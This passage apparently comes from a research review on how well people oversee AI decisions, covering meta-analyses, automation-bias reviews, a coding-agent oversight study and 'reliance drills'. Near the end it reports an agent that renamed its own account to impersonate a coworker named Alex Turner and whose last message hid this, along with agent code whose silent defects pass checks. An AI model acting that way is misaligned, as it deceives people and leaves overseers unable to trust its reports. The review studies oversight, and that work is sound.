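| People alone | 0.64 | −0.6 to 1.9 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −2.4 to 1.9 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −3.8 to 4.4 |
| The AI alone, where it was better than the people | −0.53 | −2.8 to 1.7 |

Suppose the accuracy of an agency's caseworkers has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The second row then means that caseworkers with AI could be anywhere from 24 points less accurate to 19 points more accurate than the caseworkers alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of settings would show synergy even though the average is negative. A similar share of the raw effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy was positive (140 of 315, or 44%).

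The last row applies to institutions that buy an AI because it outperforms their staff. On average, human review makes such an AI's results worse, but by the same calculation it would improve them in about a third of settings. An institution that knows only that the AI is better therefore cannot tell whether its own staff will add errors or remove them.

These intervals are rough. The calculation assumes that the published τ² is the total variance within and between experiments, which is consistent with the published I² figures. A few extreme results probably widen the intervals, and the unit of measurement may too. The same 5-point gain is a g of 0.5 if people's scores have a standard deviation of 10, and a g of 1 if it is 5. The same calculation is not possible for the AutoAnalysis paper, which does not give τ².

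The averages are stable. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out any one effect size, experiment or paper, their 2024 synergy estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. The estimate summarizes those experiments well but is a poor guide to what any one hospital or agency should expect.

### Do journals favour good news?

If journals prefer positive results, they will publish small experiments mainly when these happen to find a large effect. Meta-analysts therefore check whether smaller studies report larger effects, often with Egger's test.

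| Result of Egger's test | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Small studies report larger effects (p = 0.002) | Small studies report larger effects (p < 0.001) |
| Synergy | No clear sign (p = 0.44) | No clear sign (p = 0.098) |

The published gains over people working alone may therefore be too high. A second method, trim-and-fill, estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the results, and it found none missing in AutoAnalysis. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this does not settle the question. There may also be an explanation other than missing studies. For example, researchers may study specialists in small groups and choose tasks on which AI helps them a lot.

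Vaccaro and colleagues argue that publication bias is unlikely to explain their negative synergy result, because journals would presumably favour studies in which people and AI did well together. This is reasonable for synergy, but it does not apply to how often people catch an AI's mistakes. A paper in which experienced radiologists accept an AI's obvious mistakes is more striking than one in which they notice them, so journals may favour studies in which people miss the mistakes, and Romeo and Conti do not test for this bias.

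### How Romeo and Conti found their studies

Romeo and Conti report that their PubMed search returned 31 results, of which they included three. Google Scholar returned 17 and Scopus one. Even if they included all 18 of these, at least 14 of the review's 35 studies came from ScienceDirect, the reference lists of included articles or the researchers' personal files. By comparison, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt retrieved 13,821 papers for their 2012 review and kept 74.

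Romeo and Conti acknowledge that their query "lacked sensitivity" and missed several relevant studies. Another team could repeat their database searches but not reproduce the contents of their files. Studies they already knew, or that other articles cited, may also be those with the most memorable results.

The two researchers agreed almost perfectly on which studies to include, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they applied their rules consistently to the studies they screened, but it does not measure how many relevant studies they missed.

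A conference abstract from September 2025, *Cognitive Biases in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), opens in almost the same words as the article and covers the same four databases, but it reports 17 studies and the article reports 35. It probably describes an earlier stage of the same review. Only five of the 35 studies appeared in 2025, so new publications cannot explain most of the increase. The number of studies seems to have depended heavily on how the researchers searched.

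The review's total of 19,774 participants also makes its evidence look broader than it is. About three quarters of them come from four studies, including 9,000 from the aeroplane experiment. The total also undercounts Agudo and colleagues' two experiments on guilt, listing 80 and 160 participants when they had 150 and 260.

Romeo and Conti make a more serious mistake in their review when they summarize the Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. They cite the experiments as suggesting that experts follow advice selectively, but only the citizens in those experiments did so, not the civil servants.

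The review is therefore useful as a list of possible causes of automation bias and of experiments worth reading. It is not a complete survey, and readers cannot use it to estimate how often the bias occurs.

### A meta-analysis by AI agents

In AutoAnalysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts of 15,495 records and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then looked for the full text of each, included 420 papers and extracted their results. The system records the reason for every decision.

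Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked 30 papers at each of the three steps. They call this "a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study" and do not report how often they agreed with the agents. They also had Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, audit another 30 papers at each step.

| Step | Result of the AI audit | What a sample of 30 allows (calculated 95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening abstracts | 90% agreement | 74% to 97% agreement |
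| Reading full texts | 83% agreement | 66% to 93% agreement |
| Extracting numbers | No errors found | Errors in up to about 1 paper in 10 |

Samples this small are especially poor at revealing missed studies. The screening agent rejected 13,092 records. If 2% of these were eligible, AutoAnalysis would be missing about 260 papers, more than half the number it includes. A random sample of 30 records would contain about 25 rejected ones, and there is a 60% chance that none of those 25 would be eligible. An audit of 300 rejected records would almost certainly find at least one missed study.

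The agents may also have excluded papers because they were behind paywalls. They looked for open-access copies of all papers except those by one publisher, and the paper does not report how many of the 1,983 full-text rejections occurred because no agent could find a readable copy. In the audit, the disagreements at this stage arose because Claude could not get the full text.

Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than agreement with an independent human expert. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar errors. If they do, the auditing model would approve the mistakes it shares with the model it checks, as a human reviewer does with shared mistakes.

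Human reviewers make mistakes too, as the participant numbers in Romeo and Conti's review show. Jacomuzzi and colleagues no longer have the records that would explain why they dropped 12 of the 30 publications that passed their first screening. AutoAnalysis keeps its records, so outsiders can look for errors and the next update can correct them. It also reached nearly the same results as the 2024 meta-analysis from almost entirely different studies. This is reassuring, but the same three researchers designed both and used the same statistical model, so any flaw in their approach could appear in both.

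Researchers who use such tools may not check their output. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system in which language models help with each stage of a literature review and a person must approve certain steps before the work continues. Of 63 postgraduate students, researchers and industry professionals surveyed after using it briefly, 22 (34.9%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

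The survey suggests that a required approval can become a formality, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Islam and colleagues asked people what they would do, and people describe their own reliance on AI inaccurately. Some of the 22 who said they would skip the checks might check carefully if their names were on the review, and the other 41 might skip the checks when a deadline is near.

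### Reviews that do not measure behaviour

Many reviews about overreliance contain no figures on how often people accept wrong advice. All ten reviews in the map by Jacomuzzi and colleagues are non-systematic, and none pools measurements of psychological effects. Five name trust as a mechanism, and four recommend education or training. These counts show what the reviews cover, but they are not evidence that trust causes overreliance or that training reduces it. Several of the reviews may also rest on the same few experiments.

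The ten reviews mostly assume that AI supports a person who makes the decision. Seven describe AI as a support tool, four discuss automation mainly as a risk, and none describes AI fully replacing the human decision-maker. This assumption fits most hospitals reasonably well, but it means the reviews do not consider whether the AI would do better alone. Two recommend human oversight as a remedy for bias, although it is not yet clear whether people can provide it.

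Other reviews analyse how errors might happen. For example, *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* (Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, 2024) uses bowtie analysis, a safety engineering method that places an unwanted event in a diagram between its causes and its consequences. A hospital could use the diagram to plan safeguards, but would need experiments to learn which of them work. The security review that counted how often articles used words such as "sensor" provides even less evidence about reliance.

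Jacomuzzi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rate the quality of the ten reviews and that they left out two major databases of computer science papers. They also point out that experiments on remedies exist, such as Buçinca's on cognitive forcing, but that the reviews they found rarely bring such evidence together.

### When several reviews count the same study

When several reviews agree, they may be describing the same experiments, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. Jacomuzzi and colleagues did not measure how much the sources of their ten reviews overlap, and they warn that the counts may reflect repeated use of a few well-known studies.

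Some of the reviews overlap in other places too. The antidepressant study by Jacobs and colleagues is in both the 2024 meta-analysis and Romeo and Conti's review. The mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists is in both Romeo and Conti's review and Sánchez's. Berger and colleagues reached their finding about feedback by reinterpreting the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis, without adding new ones. AutoAnalysis took some of its starting studies from the review of language models in medicine by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, so those two are not independent either.

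The larger reviews overlap only partly. At least 16 of Romeo and Conti's 35 studies fall outside the period that the 2024 meta-analysis covers. But some of the studies in which professionals accepted wrong advice appear in more than one review, and three reviews that cite the same 27 radiologists provide evidence from only those 27 people.

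## Where is the evidence thin?

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of decisions that people make with an algorithm's help. They classed more than half (149) as medical and 62 as general tasks that belong to no particular field. The other 63 cover criminal justice, finance, hiring, education, content moderation, business management, public services and security, an average of about eight trials per field. The real imbalance may be smaller, because the instructions for their AI search tool gave "a doctor or judge" as examples of experts. Only 68 of the trials took place in real workplaces.

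The balance between fields also depends on the search topic. *Who Does What?* (2026) covers 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 on decisions people make with language models. Medicine again comes first, with 29 papers, followed by recommender systems with 8. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), which reviews 54 experiments on "human-AI teaming", the most common field is gaming, with 10. Aviation, military and space applications have 7 and security has 5. These counts may make defence look better covered than it is, because 17 of all 54 experiments used commercial video games such as *Rocket League* and 29 used simulations or other experimental setups. Neither review lists finance or public administration among its most common fields.

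A large literature can contain little evidence about errors. *In the Shadow of Judgment* sorts 1,493 articles from 2016 to 2024 into 13 fields of application and describes the roles of people and AI in decisions. Romeo and Conti looked specifically for experiments on automation bias and included only 35 studies.

The table gives examples of the evidence in each field.

| | Laboratory, lay people | Laboratory, professionals | Field studies of decisions | Field studies of outcomes |
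|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Some: diagnosing an invented bone disease | Many: mammograms with planted errors, doctors with GPT-4 | Several: colonoscopies with and without AI | Few: cancers that appeared between screenings in Sweden |
| Public administration and courts | Several: judging guilt, assessing teachers | Few: Dutch civil servants | Several: child-welfare hotline, Polish employment offices | Few: reoffending, unknown for people in detention |
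| Finance | Few: students assessing loans | Several: bankers, auditors | Few: suppliers that grant credit, a Chinese online lender | Few: repayment at the same firms, unknown for refused applicants |
| National security | Several: identifying aeroplanes, matching faces | Few: West Point cadets, who are still in training | Almost none in public | Accident investigations only |

### Why finance and national security have so little

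Banks and armed forces hold most of the data that could fill these gaps, and they have reasons to keep it secret. A lender that revealed which loans its officers wrongly approve would expose its weaknesses to competitors and regulators, and an army that released similar records would expose its weaknesses to enemies. Researchers therefore need an invitation or a security clearance, and outsiders often cannot check their results. Firms that expect good results may also be more willing to share their records, so published studies could make human review look better than it usually is.

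Many decisions in these fields, such as refusing a loan, also have no known right answer. If an analyst raises an alarm and no attack follows, the alarm may have been false, or the response to it may have prevented the attack.

Secrecy does not prevent all research, though. Some of the trials Wang and Baiocchi found were about sorting suspected phishing emails, analysing surveillance data and protecting children.

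### Long-term dependence

Dependence develops over months or years, unlike overreliance, which occurs in a single decision. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe dependence as a pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgement and learning, and note that it can arise without overreliance. For example, a caseworker who lets an excellent AI write every assessment might accept no wrong advice for a year, yet become less able to notice when the AI starts making mistakes.

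Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing a narrow skill such as mental arithmetic may matter little, because calculators are reliable and errors usually have minor consequences. They are more worried about language models, which are less reliable and may weaken the critical reasoning that people need to check them.

The evidence that using AI makes people worse at thinking without it is weak. *Cognitive Task Substitution, Cognitive Offloading, and Behavioral Dependency on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Technologies* (Agrawal, Sutar and Singh, 2026) maps research on the subject, and nine of its 36 included studies are conceptual papers or expert frameworks. It lists only one randomized controlled trial, in which 85 Brazilian undergraduates learned material with or without ChatGPT. On a test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% of answers right and the other group 68.5%. But the ChatGPT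 group had studied for only 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8, and may simply have learned less, so the trial does not show that using AI made them worse at thinking without it.

The review's figure that 89% of educators perceived a loss of skills comes from a qualitative study of 46 educators in Palestine, and it reflects their impressions rather than tested skills. The experiments on clinicians and executives measured how advice affected particular decisions, not how months of use affected their judgement. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that controlled experiments may miss the effects of long use, and they did not rate the quality of the studies they reviewed. The Polish colonoscopy study remains more direct evidence about professionals, although it followed doctors for only three months after AI was introduced.

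### Other gaps that all fields share

The typical trial is too small to study rare errors. A trial with the median 89 participants and 28 decisions each would contain about 2,500 decisions. If half of the participants used an AI that was wrong in 1% of cases, they would see about 12 errors in total. If they caught five of these, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 19% and 68%.

Researchers also know little about second reviewers, although the AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches. Their value depends on who can override the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases, and each of two caseworkers independently catches 40% of its errors and overturns 5% of its correct outputs. The final error rate would be about 12.4% if either caseworker could override the AI alone, and about 8.6% if both had to agree.

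| Who can override the AI | Catch rate | False-override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single caseworker | 40% | 5% | 10.5% |
| Either of two caseworkers | 64% | 9.75% | 12.4% |
| Two caseworkers, only if they agree | 16% | 0.25% | 8.6% |

Letting either caseworker override the AI catches more errors but makes the overall result worse than the AI's alone. Overriding it only when both agree improves the overall result, although it catches few errors. An institution might still prefer to let either caseworker override the AI where wrongly accepting its output is much worse than wrongly rejecting it, as with a false biometric match. Two people who see the same advice may well make the same mistakes, which would make the second reviewer less useful. Experiments would have to measure how often that happens.

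Few studies follow the people affected by the decisions. In 206 of the 274 trials, participants did laboratory tasks or judged written cases, so their decisions affected no real patient or claimant. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 reported AI incidents and found that the number involving overreliance had risen as more organisations adopted AI. But incident reports, like accident investigations, mostly leave out the errors that reviewers catch, so they do not make up for the shortage of follow-up studies.

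Evidence from outside Western countries is also scarce. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, focuses mainly on the United States because most research on court risk scores comes from there. In the review by Agrawal and colleagues, 15 of the 36 studies come from Asia, the Middle East, Africa or Latin America, but 12 of these are about students, educators or researchers. All three reviews with a language rule (Agrawal and colleagues, *Man and machine*, and Wang and Baiocchi) exclude most or all studies that are not in English. Results from one country may not apply in another where managers react differently when staff overrule a system.

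### When the AI delivers a long piece of work

In most of the experiments the reviews cover, people accept or reject a single answer. But a language model may write a 40-page report, and an AI agent, which carries out a many-step task by itself, may deliver a finished program. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance on such output is harder to measure because the output can be partly correct or concern matters on which people reasonably disagree.

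Longer work also gives the reviewer more errors to catch. Suppose a report contains five errors and she has a 40% chance of catching each one. She will catch two on average, but has only about a 1% chance of catching all five. To have a 90% chance of catching all five, she would need about a 98% chance of catching each one. A catch rate from experiments with single recommendations can therefore overstate how well she would review long reports.

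Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well 36 people who knew at least basic Python could oversee a coding agent. Each participant had the agent write code for six short tasks. The code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

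Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed it, so a manager could not have used their confidence ratings to find the faulty code.

Most participants did check the code, but many of their checks could not reveal the defect.

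| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from it | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

They fixed two more defects by other means. In one task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. A participant could rerun the supplied example, or even test a cancelled charge, and see nothing wrong. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

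Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results are similar to the finding that knowledge of the subject protects reviewers better than general familiarity with AI.

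After three tasks, participants saw how their code had performed, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The feedback may have helped, but everyone received it, so practice could also explain the improvement. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

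The 39% catch rate does not generalize to all AI-written code, because the researchers planted the defects and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The agent's first version was also wrong in four of the six tasks, which may have made participants more suspicious than they would be at work. The main results do not include how often participants broke correct code (the false-override rate).

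Real agents often take many more steps, and the mistake may come long before the final output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. Half of the original errors occurred within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it.

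Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe an agent that had to get information from a coworker named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. A reviewer who read only its last message would learn that it was waiting, but not that it had renamed the account.

This suggests reviewers should see an agent's log as well as its result. However, the study did not test human reviewers. Claude, a language model, analysed the logs, and it had the information that every run had failed. Logs of successful runs may also contain evidence that seems to contradict the agent, in which case a reviewer who followed up every contradiction would waste time on false alarms. Reading the whole log could also take so long that using the agent saves no work.

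### Testing reviewers at work

An institution can estimate how often its reviewers catch AI errors by secretly inserting known errors into the AI's output. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls this a reliance drill and compares it to the fake scam emails that companies send their staff to see who falls for them.

The organisers first choose an error that matters but is not too obvious. They can edit the AI's output by hand or instruct a language model to mislead the user. In one example, GPT-4o mini gave a convincing explanation for the wrong heart condition. They then assess the risks, run the drill, correct any harm and help staff who missed the error. Hunter and colleagues prefer to start with a simple warning, then move on to training or workplace changes if the problem continues.

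An unannounced drill during normal work is the most realistic, but it could hurt someone if the organisers cannot stop the error in time. Hunter and colleagues would never run one in live nuclear command and control, only in a separate training environment. They also warn that drills could make staff anxious, teach them to reject good advice, or drive them to use other, unmonitored AI systems.

The paper proposes reliance drills but gives no results from a workplace. Its medical example, in which doctors approve AI-drafted emails to patients, is hypothetical. The comparison with scam emails shows that companies accept this kind of test, but not that the drills would make reviewers catch more errors.

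A drill should also include outputs known to be correct, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI on a problem that the person would solve better alone, so the organisers need to know how well staff do without it. A doctor needs medical training if she could not have made the diagnosis herself, and otherwise may need more time to check.

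Drills can give an office a useful estimate of its catch rate fairly quickly. If 20 caseworkers each get one planted error a week, the office will have 100 results after five weeks. If they catch 40 of the errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 31% and 50%, or in a somewhat wider range if the caseworkers differ a lot. But five errors are far too few to judge any one caseworker, because even someone who catches 80% of errors will miss some.
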